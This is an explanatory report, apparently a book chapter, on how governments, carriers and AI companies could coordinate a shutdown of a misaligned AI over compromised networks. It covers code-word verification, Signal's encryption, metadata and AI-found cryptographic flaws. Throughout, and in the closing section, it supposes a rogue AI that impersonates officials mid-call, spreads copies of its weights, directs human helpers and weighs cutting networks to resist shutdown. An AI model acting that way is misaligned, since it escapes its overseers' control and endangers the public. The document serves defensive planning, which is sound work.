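All this concerns warnings people receive repeatedly over years, but an attacker could flood a channel in minutes. If one genuine instruction arrives among 122 identical-looking false ones, a recipient who picks one to follow has less than a 1% chance of picking the genuine one. The channel is then no more useful than a dead one, and it may be worse, because people with a dead phone know they need another way to get information.

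Suspicion that a broadcast is fake can also discredit a genuine leader. In January 2019, after months of speculation about the health of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, his government released a video address that some opponents called a fake. A week after its release, soldiers attempting a coup cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Forensic experts found no evidence that the video had been manipulated.

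### Cloned voices and faces

For the few hundred people who would lead a response, a fake call from a familiar voice is probably more dangerous than a false public alert. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. In mid-2025, someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. US officials said those attempts failed.

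In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari foiled another attempt at impersonation. The caller sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the executive was suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before. The caller hung up. An intruder who had been reading the company's messages might have known the answer. Voices are now so easy to copy that people should not treat a familiar one as evidence of identity.

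### Ways to check an order

When a caller claims to be a minister, calling back on a number from a printed list defeats an outsider who has only faked the minister's number and voice. It can fail if the attacker controls the minister's carrier, because the carrier's core network decides which phone rings when somebody dials that number. Calling from a phone on another network doesn't solve this. The call has to be verified some other way, such as by satellite phone, through an encrypted app set up beforehand or by sending a person to the minister's door.

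Code words do not depend on the carrier, but anyone who overhears one can reuse it. A printed list of single-use words prevents this. Suppose a minister and an engineer hold identical cards with 100 numbered random words. The engineer asks for word 37, the minister reads it out, and both cross it off. The minister then asks for another word to check the engineer.

An AI in the middle of the call, imitating each person to the other, could still pass the question and answer along correctly and then change the order. To prevent that, each order needs its own code. If the card has one secret word for "shut down" and another for "keep running", the AI can block the first but can't turn it into the second. Paper cards are slow to distribute, and somebody can steal or photograph them, but an attacker can't read them by breaking into a network if their contents have never been on a computer.

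Requiring several channels to agree also makes forgery harder, but it makes a true order more likely to be rejected. Suppose an order could arrive by phone, satellite and radio. An attacker has a 5% chance of being able to forge the order on each channel, and a true order has a 20% chance of not getting through on each. If the channels are independent, these invented figures give the following results.

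| Staff act when the order arrives on | A false order succeeds | A true order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one channel | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% |

Requiring two of three channels to confirm an order seems sensible here, but a stricter test for false orders also makes blocking messages more effective. An attacker who knows the rule may therefore switch from forging messages to blocking them. Under this rule, cutting off one channel completely would raise the chance that a true order fails from 10% to 36%.

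Checking an order also takes time. If each of 40 sites calls back to confirm a shutdown order and each call takes ten minutes, one officer needs six hours and 40 minutes to answer them all, more than half of the 12 hours the defenders had to spare. Ten officers could do it in 40 minutes. CPO Magazine quotes advice to drill for the failure of an alert system, and a government could use the same drills to find out how many officers it needs.

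## What encryption protects when the network is hostile

Ministers and engineers can use a printed card of code words to confirm a short order, but they also need long conversations to work out what the order should be. End-to-end encryption can stop intruders inside the carrier's network from listening to those conversations, but the intruders can still interfere in other ways.

### One message from Leeds to Boston

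Suppose the woman in Leeds uses the encrypted app Signal to tell her colleague in Boston to shut down a server hall at noon. Their phones must first agree on a secret key over a network that an attacker may be recording.

Diffie–Hellman lets two phones agree on a secret even if someone is listening to everything they send. In a toy version, both phones start from two public numbers, 5 and 23. The first phone picks a private number, 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The second does the same with the private number 15 and sends 19. The first phone then raises 19 to the sixth power, the second raises 8 to the fifteenth, and after dividing by 23 both are left with 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 but still has to work out 6 or 15. With numbers this small, anyone could find them by trial and error. Signal uses points on an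 elliptic curve instead, and the best publicly known method of attack would take ordinary computers longer than the age of the universe, though nobody has proved that there is no faster one.

Kret and Schmidt (2023), in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol*, explain how this works even if the colleague's phone is switched off. Beforehand, that phone uploads several public keys to Signal's server: a long-term identity key, a signed key that it replaces every week or month, and a stock of keys for single use. It also uploads post-quantum keys, a newer type meant to resist future quantum computers. Her phone downloads a set, checks the signatures, creates a fresh key of its own and calculates

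shared key = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS).

Each DH is a Diffie–Hellman secret from a different pairing of her keys with the colleague's. SS is another secret, which her phone sends encrypted with the post-quantum key. The function KDF combines all five secrets into one key, which an attacker missing even one of the five can't compute.

When someone messages a colleague on Signal, the carrier sees her phone connect to Signal's servers, and sees when it sends data and roughly how much. If an intruder alters the message on the way, the colleague's phone can't decrypt it and rejects it.

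The weak point is when her phone downloads the colleague's keys. Somebody who controlled the app's server could supply their own keys, read her message and pass it on. A carrier can't easily do this, because the phone's connection to the server is also encrypted. A hijacker with a fraudulent certificate might manage it if the app doesn't restrict which certificates it accepts. The two people can detect a swap by comparing fingerprints of their identity keys, either by scanning a code on each other's screens or by reading out the digits. Reading them out by phone is less reliable now that software can clone voices. Kret and Schmidt warn that without such a check, users have no cryptographic guarantee of who is at the other end. Most people never check, so WhatsApp and Apple have added public logs that make a swapped key easier to detect.

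Phones using the Signal protocol keep replacing their encryption keys during a conversation. Someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, or later ones once the phones have agreed on a new secret (Connell and Schmidt, 2025, *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*).

In 2025 Signal added post-quantum keys to this renewal process too. They take up more than 1,000 bytes, compared with 32 for the older kind, so an attacker in the network could have picked out the large messages and dropped them to keep the phones on old keys. Signal therefore splits each key into small pieces and adds spares, so that a phone can rebuild the key from any large enough set of pieces. To stop the renewal, an attacker has to block nearly all the messages, which users will notice.

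Encryption can do little more against a hostile carrier than protect a message's contents and expose any change to them. It can't force the carrier to deliver the message.

### What contact records reveal

Metadata alone can show who is organising a response. Suppose the intruders in a carrier see these records one evening. The case is invented.

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | An engineer at a data centre calls an AI company's security desk for 11 minutes |
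| 21:04 | The security desk calls a ministry's duty officer |
| 21:12 to 21:31 | The duty officer calls the network chiefs of three carriers |
| 23:15 | The phones of the duty officer and all three chiefs connect to the same mast in Westminster |

The engineer probably noticed something, and the carriers are probably about to act on it. The duty officer took part in four of the five calls, so cutting off that phone at 21:10 would have separated the people who had the evidence from those who run the routers. By 23:15 the attacker also knows where they are meeting.

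If everyone had used Signal, the carrier would not have had the numbers they called, but it would still have known which mast each phone was using and when data arrived. An attacker who can watch both ends of a conversation can link them by matching the times at which data is sent and received. Suppose an app has 10 million users in a country and 0.5% of them receive something in any given second. One message from the engineer leaves 50,000 possible recipients. A second leaves about 250, a third leaves one or two, and after a fourth the real recipient is almost certainly the only one left. Real traffic is messier, since some phones receive data constantly and would match every time, but more messages usually resolve this.

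Research on real phone records suggests that metadata can reveal private facts. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford published a study of phone metadata from about 800 volunteers. One volunteer had been in contact with a cardiology group, a medical laboratory, a drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this person had a heart rhythm disorder and confirmed it from public sources. An earlier study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the locations of 1.5 million phone users over 15 months. Four points, each an approximate place and hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Linking a record to a name takes further information, which a carrier already has.

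Messaging companies differ in how much user data they keep. When an American court demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, the company could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. Keeping so few records limits what someone who breaks into Signal can learn, but not what someone monitoring traffic at the carrier can learn.

### Ways round the encryption

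Most successful attacks on encrypted messages don't break the encryption. Spyware on a phone can read a message before the app encrypts it or after it decrypts it. In 2019 WhatsApp found that attackers had used spyware from the Israeli company NSO against about 1,400 WhatsApp users. Attackers usually don't need to control the network to install spyware, but control can help. In 2023 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that somebody had used equipment in an Egyptian carrier's network to redirect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an opposition politician, to a site that tried to install spyware.

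Many apps identify users by phone number and text a code when someone sets up an account on a new phone, so whoever receives the text can take over the account. Criminals get these codes by persuading a carrier's staff to move the victim's number to another SIM card, while intruders who control the carrier could read them directly. In August 2022 attackers broke into Twilio, the company that sent Signal's codes, which put about 1,900 accounts at risk. They searched for three numbers, and one of those users reported losing an account. A thief who takes over a Signal account does not receive its old messages, and a PIN can block the takeover. Without that protection, the thief can pose as the owner until contacts notice that the encryption key has changed.

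Apps also let people link a laptop to their account by scanning a code. Google's researchers reported in February 2025 that groups aligned with Russia had disguised such codes as invitations to group chats. People who scanned them, including Ukrainian soldiers, linked the attackers' devices to their accounts, and the attackers then received a copy of every new message. Backups are another weak point, because a message that crossed the network safely may be stored in a cloud account whose key the storage company holds. Users can also expose messages by mistake. In March 2025 the US national security adviser added a journalist to a Signal group discussing air strikes on Yemen, and the journalist received the plans along with the other members.

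| Method | What the attacker gains | Whether it needs control of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware on a phone | Everything the owner can read | No, though control can help deliver it |
| Takeover through a phone number | New messages, and the owner's identity | No, but control makes it much easier |
| False linked device | New messages, sometimes old ones | No |
| Cloud backup | Old messages | No |
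| Matching the times of messages | Who is talking to whom | Yes, at both ends |
| Blocking the app | Silence | Yes, or control of the app's servers |

Blocking is the crudest of these and perhaps the most useful to an attacker in an emergency. An intruder who controls a carrier could block Signal and leave ordinary calls working. Ministers in a hurry might then switch to ordinary calls, which the intruder can hear, unless they had already agreed on another channel.

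### Official advice and the argument over access

In December 2024, in response to Salt Typhoon's intrusions, the American cybersecurity agency CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications and to assume that attackers could intercept or alter anything else. Police forces have often complained about apps that use this encryption. CISA also advised officials and politicians to stop relying on login codes sent by text and to set a PIN with their carrier. These measures help protect against interception by intruders in a carrier's network, but they do little to protect location records.

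An FBI official who briefed reporters that month recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that still lets a company hand over readable messages under a court order. Police argue that because a judge can authorise a house search or a wiretap, a warrant should also cover messages in any app. When Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023, police and child-protection groups objected that the company could no longer scan private messages for images of abuse. End-to-end encryption does take away these sources of evidence, and metadata does not always make up for them.

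The case against government access to encrypted data is that nobody knows how to limit it to authorized people. Fifteen computer security experts argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that such access would make systems more complex and concentrate keys where attackers could steal them. Two officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ responded in 2018 by proposing that a company could silently add an investigator to a conversation without weakening the encryption. Apple, Google and WhatsApp were among those who objected that this would require deceiving users about who was in the conversation. An intruder who gained control of the feature could also add people secretly. Britain later sought access to backups instead, and in February 2025, after a secret government order, Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage.

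When the threat is an attack on a coordinated response, the argument against giving authorities access to encrypted messages is stronger than the argument for it. The intruders would already be in the carriers' networks, and an access system would give them another target, which could expose the officials' own messages. Access also wouldn't help the authorities much against a misaligned AI, which could write its own encryption software, though it might help them watch human accomplices who used popular apps.

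### What AI found in November and December 2026

All of this assumes that the mathematics behind encryption is sound, which AI has begun to test. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Two larger announcements followed within days of each other, and news reports often confused them.

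On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American post-quantum standards. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) describes as 21 specialists, had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the discovery concerns how fast the work needed for an attack grows with *n*, the size of each structured part of the lattice. That work is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If it were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply it by 2¹⁷, or about 130,000, compared with 2²⁵⁶ if the work grew as 2ⁿ.

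In practice the standards keep *n* at 256, and the real formula starts from an enormous base. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks on those versions need much less computation and are still infeasible. But the group expects the new attack to improve, and it advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break both. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

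The other discovery matters more for messages people are sending now. On 2 December American agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are keeping the methods secret.

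They have not named the algorithms either. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy, so outsiders have been reading the NSA's advice for clues. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but still allows RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one Signal uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same large curves and RSA. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it affected RSA as well as elliptic curves, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum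 Cryptography Advisory*.

Hurst's objection makes the NSA's list much weaker evidence. Chrome's behaviour since then fits Valsorda's reading somewhat better. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use keys on one of the common 256-bit curves. But Google could be doing that as a precaution, and the case remains circumstantial.

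### If somebody exploited the weakness

If Valsorda is right and an attacker can calculate a private key from a public one on these curves, the consequences would differ for messages the attacker has already recorded and messages people are still sending.

Recorded messages are at risk if the key exchange relied on the weak curve alone. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An intruder who had spent years in a carrier's network could have a large archive. *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, points out that most people needn't mind if somebody reads their shopping history in 75 years. But an emergency plan stays sensitive until somebody uses it. If officials used encrypted chat two years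 ago to agree on who may order a shutdown and where they would meet, the attacker could learn both.

Signal's users are better protected because the app has mixed a post-quantum secret into new conversations since 2023, so an attacker would have to break both that and the older elliptic-curve secret. Current browsers do the same with websites that support it. The NSA's haste surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, but a combined key should be at least as hard to break as the older key alone. Older conversations are more exposed, and CyberInsider's *Signal adds post quantum triple ratchet protocol for stronger security* notes that out-of-date versions of the app can still connect without the newest protection. Without post-quantum renewal, an attacker who once copied the keys from a phone and could break the curve might follow the conversation indefinitely.

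Live messages are still open to impersonation, because the combined keys hide the content but don't prove who sent it. That proof depends on Signal's identity keys, which still rely on the elliptic curve. An attacker who broke the curve could work out the colleague's private identity key from the public one and, with access to the app's server, sign false keys in the colleague's name. The fingerprints would still match, so comparing them, which normally exposes a swapped key, would show nothing wrong. Even a slow and expensive attack might be worthwhile against a few hundred officials, since each has one identity key that can last for years.

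Forged signatures would also affect more than messaging, because website certificates, software updates and many DNSSEC records use the same family of curves. The hijacker of Softaculous had to trick a company into issuing a certificate, but someone who could calculate that company's private key could forge one. Replacing signatures takes longer than replacing key exchanges, because a system remains exposed as long as it accepts any of the old keys. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) recommends that ordinary users install updates promptly.

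No public evidence shows that anyone has used the weaknesses, and secrecy about the methods probably delays criminals and foreign governments. It would offer less protection against a misaligned AI of the kind that helped find the weaknesses, since such a model could presumably find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

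## Communications for governments, armed forces and emergency services

Encryption does not help if the network cannot carry the message. Many officials, soldiers and emergency workers have other ways to communicate, but some of these rely on the same carriers as the public's phones.

### Priority calls

In a disaster, so many people phone at once that most calls fail for lack of a free line. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) moves American officials' calls to the front of the queue when they enter a PIN. The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same for mobile calls.

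Suppose an exchange has 1,000 lines and calls last 100 seconds on average, so ten lines become free each second. If 500 people try to call each second, an ordinary caller has a 2% chance of getting a line on each attempt. A caller using the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gets the next free line, usually within about a tenth of a second, and no call in progress is cut off.

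CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)* puts the service's success rate at 98%. WaterISAC's *Emergency Communications Month*, a notice for water companies, gives a more cautious figure of over 90% for GETS and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, about 95% of more than 10,000 GETS calls got through. CISA describes the typical users as people who manage an emergency during its first 24 to 72 hours.

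These rates apply to networks that are busy or partly damaged. Priority does not help if intruders have wiped a carrier's core, as at Kyivstar, because no line comes free. AT&T (2024) describes WPS as running over its commercial mobile network, so an intruder in that network's management systems could perhaps switch the priority off. GETS works from landlines, satellite phones and any national mobile carrier, which helps someone who has a second phone on another network.

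Reserving a mobile network for priority users can also shut out the public and responders whose phones aren't registered. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the City of London Police had the carrier O2 reserve its masts around Aldgate for registered phones. The emergency services' joint command group had decided against this, partly because some responders might not have a registered phone. O2's customers lost hundreds of thousands of calls.

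### FirstNet and its European counterparts

FirstNet, the American network for first responders, has its own radio frequencies and core, and it pushes ordinary customers off those frequencies when a mast is crowded. About 31,000 American agencies and organisations subscribe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026). But FirstNet relies on AT&T's masts, and AT&T's outage in February 2024 took it down too. AT&T told subscribers about the outage almost an hour after it had restored their service, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet*. Police and fire departments also have separate local radio systems, which carry voice but not high-speed data.

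FirstNet's record in emergencies is mixed. Fierce Network's *FirstNet under the microscope in reauthorization hearing* quotes testimony that it worked without interruption during the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, while commercial networks were congested. But *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that government auditors found the network was not sufficiently available during the 2023 Maui wildfires. Few responders there subscribed to it, and Maui's fire chief said his department had no FirstNet devices at the time.

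In July 2026, AT&T (2026) announced a new FirstNet core, physically separate from its commercial one. A month later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture* (2026) warned that FirstNet traffic may still cross shared AT&T equipment. Both can be true because traffic that uses a separate core can still pass through shared masts.

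The inspector general's staff had wanted to attack FirstNet using Salt Typhoon's methods, to see whether AT&T would notice. AT&T worried about the risk to a live emergency network and about whether the contract allowed such a test, and the two sides could not agree. The concern about risk is reasonable, because a botched test could cut off ambulance crews, but it doesn't explain why AT&T also declined to share the results of tests it had already commissioned. AT&T cited contractual limits for that refusal. As a result, nobody outside the company can say how well FirstNet would withstand an intruder in AT&T's systems.

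The legal authority of the federal body that oversees FirstNet expires on 22 February 2027. The House passed an extension in April 2026, but by mid-November the Senate had not taken it up. The network could keep operating without that body, though the law names no replacement. Verizon and T-Mobile sell rival services, and the emergency centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, subscribes to FirstNet and both rivals in case one fails.

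Many European emergency services use TETRA, a digital radio standard whose networks have their own masts. If a mast fails, TETRA handsets can connect directly to each other over short distances. Ireland's police, fire and ambulance services use a TETRA network. Telecompaper's *Motorola extends Irish Tetra network contract until end-2029* reports that the network operator's contract runs to December 2029.

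Even a dedicated network may depend on ordinary cables. In June 2017, the Pedrógão Grande fires in Portugal killed more than 60 people and burned the cables that linked several masts of Siresp, the national emergency network. Crews near those masts could talk to each other but not to distant commanders. Ericsson's head in Portugal now wants to replace Siresp's ageing equipment after further trouble in blackouts and storms, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson urges modernisation of Portugal's emergency network*. Ericsson has a commercial interest in the replacement, but the problem is real. Britain plans to replace its own TETRA network with a service on the mobile carrier EE's masts, which would make it dependent on EE much as FirstNet depends on AT&T.

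A control room can also fail while officers' radios still work. In October 2026, Oakland police lost their phones, internet and dispatch system at the same time and redirected 911 calls to the county sheriff, according to *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down* (2026).

### Radios that need no carrier

High-frequency (HF) radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so two stations can talk across a continent without any infrastructure between them. Each needs only a radio, an aerial and a power source such as a car battery. The American government coordinates such stations through a programme called SHARES. CISA's *SHARES Program Information* lists more than 3,290 stations in over 590 federal, state and industry organisations, with about 200 channels. If one station can't reach the recipient, others relay the message.

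The HF radio network has very little capacity. Even if all 200 channels were usable throughout, it would take about 50 minutes for every station to send one three-minute message. In practice it would take longer, because the best frequencies change with distance and time of day. Solar flares can also interrupt HF radio, as they did in the Caribbean during Hurricane Irma in September 2017. Anyone with a receiver can listen to unencrypted messages, and a strong enough transmitter can jam them. An AI without radio hardware of its own would find either difficult unless it took over someone else's.

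A message sent over SHARES must also go to a federal body and concern national security or an emergency, according to CISA's *Accessing SHARES*. Two cloud companies therefore could not simply use it to arrange a shutdown between themselves.

Amateur radio operators add many more stations and much practice. ARRL's *SHARES Interoperability Exercise to Use 5 MHz Channels, Involve Amateur Radio* (2016) describes a plan for government and amateur stations in Pennsylvania to contact each other on shared channels. American amateurs may not encrypt their messages, so they should not carry secret plans, though they could pass on a request for an ambulance.

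Governments can reach far more people by broadcasting. The United States has 77 radio stations with backup generators and fuel that can together reach over 90% of the population with a message from the president. But the message may not reach those stations, or the other stations that are meant to relay it. In the first national test, in November 2011, nearly a fifth of the broadcasters and cable operators that reported back had not received the test message.

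### Military satellites and nuclear orders

Armed forces have the strongest systems but use them for only a small part of their traffic. The six American AEHF satellites, which Canada, Britain and the Netherlands also use, resist jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions, and can pass messages to one another without a ground station. Each can carry about 430 megabits per second, which is enough for commanders but far too little for a whole army's email. That capacity equals roughly 4,300 phone calls at the 100 kilobits per second assumed earlier for a satellite call.

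Most everyday military traffic in the United States goes over lines leased from carriers, and the Pentagon also rents commercial satellite capacity, including from Starlink. The hacking group Salt Typhoon, which has broken into carriers, also spent most of 2024 inside one state's Army National Guard network. An attack on several carriers would probably leave senior commanders able to talk but make communication difficult for supply depots and bases.

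Nuclear command systems are built to deliver a few short orders under the worst conditions. Very-low-frequency radio can reach a submerged submarine, but at no more than a few hundred bits per second, and the submarine can't reply by the same means. Aircraft can transmit the orders if the ground stations are gone. In October 2010, a faulty circuit card cut an American base's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, but the Air Force said it could still have controlled them from an aircraft.

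British submarines also carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Because the prime minister decides this years before anyone might need it, the commander can follow the instructions without any communication.

### Hotlines between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in full. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline the following year. It carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think. The first cable ran through several European countries, and a bulldozer near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer's plough each cut it by accident. The two governments later added satellite links. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, they exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline, which showed that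 they could use it to negotiate as well as to make announcements.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In a crisis over a rogue AI, each government might also suspect that the other had released the AI, or that the AI was impersonating the other on the hotline.

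### The end of copper phone lines

Old copper phone lines have served as an unplanned backup. The exchange sends electricity down the line, so a plain phone works during a power cut for as long as the exchange has batteries or fuel. Calls also go through older switching equipment, which may keep working if a carrier's newer data network fails. A phone on a fibre connection needs power in the building and shares a network with the internet service, so one attack could disable both.

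Britain will switch off its old phone network on 31 January 2027. Telecompaper's *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre* reports that about a million lines, including 300,000 business lines, were still in use less than 100 days before that date. Openreach's *Time for a big switch up as PSTN switch off looms* reports that more than 12,000 lines serve lifts.

The United States has no single date for retiring its copper telephone network. In January 2026 AT&T was allowed to start retiring over 30% of its copper area outside California, and it plans to retire most of the rest outside that state by the end of 2029, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint* (2026). In March the FCC made retirement quicker and said that its new rules override state rules that obstruct it (FCC, 2026). The FCC then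 allowed AT&T to end copper phone service at more than 184,000 places in California, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Gets FCC Approval for Calif. Copper Retirement* (2026), but in July it was still considering whether to set aside California's own rules.

The carriers have a good case on cost, since old equipment is expensive to maintain and the first batch of AT&T closures affected only about 90,000 customers. Under 30% of American households still had a landline at the time of AT&T's 2024 outage, according to the Congressional Research Service. The loss matters more for a control room, ministry or data centre with an old phone on the wall, because staff may discover only in an emergency that the phone now runs through the router.

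### Who gives the orders

Even when agencies' radios work, it may be unclear who is in charge. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes an imaginary attack in 2030 that cuts power, payments and phone lines across the United States. CISA would coordinate the civilian response but has no clear power to direct the other agencies, which would meet through an informal forum called the Cyber Unified Coordination Group.

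Suppose the FBI wants a data centre kept running to preserve evidence, and CISA wants it switched off. Normally, they could phone the White House and get an answer. If the phones are down, each may follow its own plan, and the data centre's staff may receive two contradictory orders, both genuine. In terms of the earlier test, deciding takes longer even if every agency is competent.

CSIS recommends a more authoritative lead organisation and a physical operations centre, where officials from CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and state and local governments could work side by side. The centre is a sensible proposal because a network intruder can't cut off or impersonate people talking in the same room. It would help most if staff were already there when the attack began. But the proposed participants include no carriers, cloud operators or AI companies,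 although CSIS notes in the same analysis that private companies own most critical infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate.

The proposed centre would build on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme for working with companies and foreign partners, but CISA's 2027 budget proposal would cut roughly $29 million from that programme and a related one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency expects to save the money through cheaper contracts, so the cut may not reduce the programmes' work.

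### The people without a channel

A response to a misaligned AI would depend on several groups that have no emergency network of their own.

| Group | What they would have to do | Existing arrangements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Identify the system and find its copies | Incident reports to governments | Reports travel over ordinary networks |
| Cloud operators | Switch off the right machines | Priority calls, for staff who enrol | Carriers must be working |
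| Network engineers | Block false routes and restore equipment | SHARES for some, otherwise chat rooms and mailing lists | Few engineers have a radio |
| Foreign counterparts | Do all of this in their own countries | Hotlines and lists of official contacts | Few links to private staff |

California requires large AI developers to report, within 24 hours, any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That deadline is short by regulatory standards, but it is twice the 12 hours the defenders had to spare in the earlier examples.

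Engineers have begun to set up their own communication channels. SCTE (2017), a professional society for the cable industry, published a guide to using SHARES radio. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, set up a hotline in 2002 that let engineers call another network by its routing number, but the calls ran over the internet. The United Nations opened a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents in 2024, and more than 100 countries joined. In an outage, officials could use a printed copy of the directory to check who somebody is.

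### Decisions or only orders

A government needs little communications capacity to make a decision. A few ministers and commanders could argue for hours over a single military satellite channel, or meet in person and send questions out by police radio. If a misaligned AI were running in two known data centres in the same country, they could probably decide what to do within 12 hours and send officers to both sites.

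Governments could consult each other over hotlines, military links and embassy radios, but they would then have to reach private staff at the forty sites in a dozen countries, who have none of these. Those staff would have questions, such as which machines to switch off and whether a hospital depends on them. Without a way to ask, they could safely act only on an order explained to them beforehand. Today's systems could therefore carry a prepared order to everyone involved, but probably not the discussion needed to devise one.

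Giving satellite phones to the engineers and managers who lack an emergency channel would not cost much. At perhaps $1,500 each, phones for 500 people would cost about $750,000, plus subscriptions. It would be harder to choose the 500, replace those who change jobs, and call them all every month to check that they answer.

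## Whether an AI could cut communications without cutting itself off

Defenders need the network to organise, and a misaligned AI running on other people's computers needs it too. If the AI reaches those computers through the carriers it is attacking, an outage could hurt the AI as much as it hurts the defenders.

### The argument for restraint

The case for expecting such an AI to hold back has three premises.

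1. A misaligned AI needs data centres, links between its copies, money and human helpers.
2. It reaches all of these over the same networks that its opponents use.
3. It can't cut its opponents off without cutting itself off too.

If all three are true, a broad cut would also harm the AI, which gives it a reason to leave the networks running. This argument applies only to deliberate attacks, because an AI that causes an outage by mistake, as Chin and colleagues imagine, has not weighed the consequences.

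The first premise is mostly right, but some of these needs are far more urgent than others. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, power, robots and factories. He argues that it needs all five to operate worldwide, but only some of them to keep going in one place. His list leaves out money and human helpers, which an AI without robots or factories would presumably use to get the same work done.

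A copy of an AI in a data centre can keep running without the internet because its chips exchange data over cables inside the building, but it needs electricity from a grid that people run. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), a post on the AI Impacts blog, adds that AI chips last about five to seven years and that replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. An AI might learn to do all this work itself, but the post argues that it would be risking its future on untested skills. This gives an AI a good reason not to kill everyone but little reason to avoid causing a 12-hour phone outage, which would not wear out its chips.

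Losing the links between copies would matter sooner, mainly because the AI could no longer copy itself. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second could send them in 80 seconds, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second in about 22 hours. A shortwave radio link of 3 kilobits per second would take about 85 years, but it could send a 1,000-character instruction in under three seconds. A cut that left only slow links would therefore stop the AI from spreading, but its existing copies could still agree on a plan.

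*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* records a disagreement about how many human helpers an AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, suggests that a few thousand people, directed by the AI through cameras and earpieces, might be enough alongside millions of robots. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is so scattered. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, for example, and someone has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables. If Lee is right, the AI would need a working network to direct its helpers, and some of them would have to maintain that network.

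The second premise holds for an AI on rented servers, apart from some private links. The third is the weakest, because an AI might get round it in several ways.

### Ways to avoid the damage

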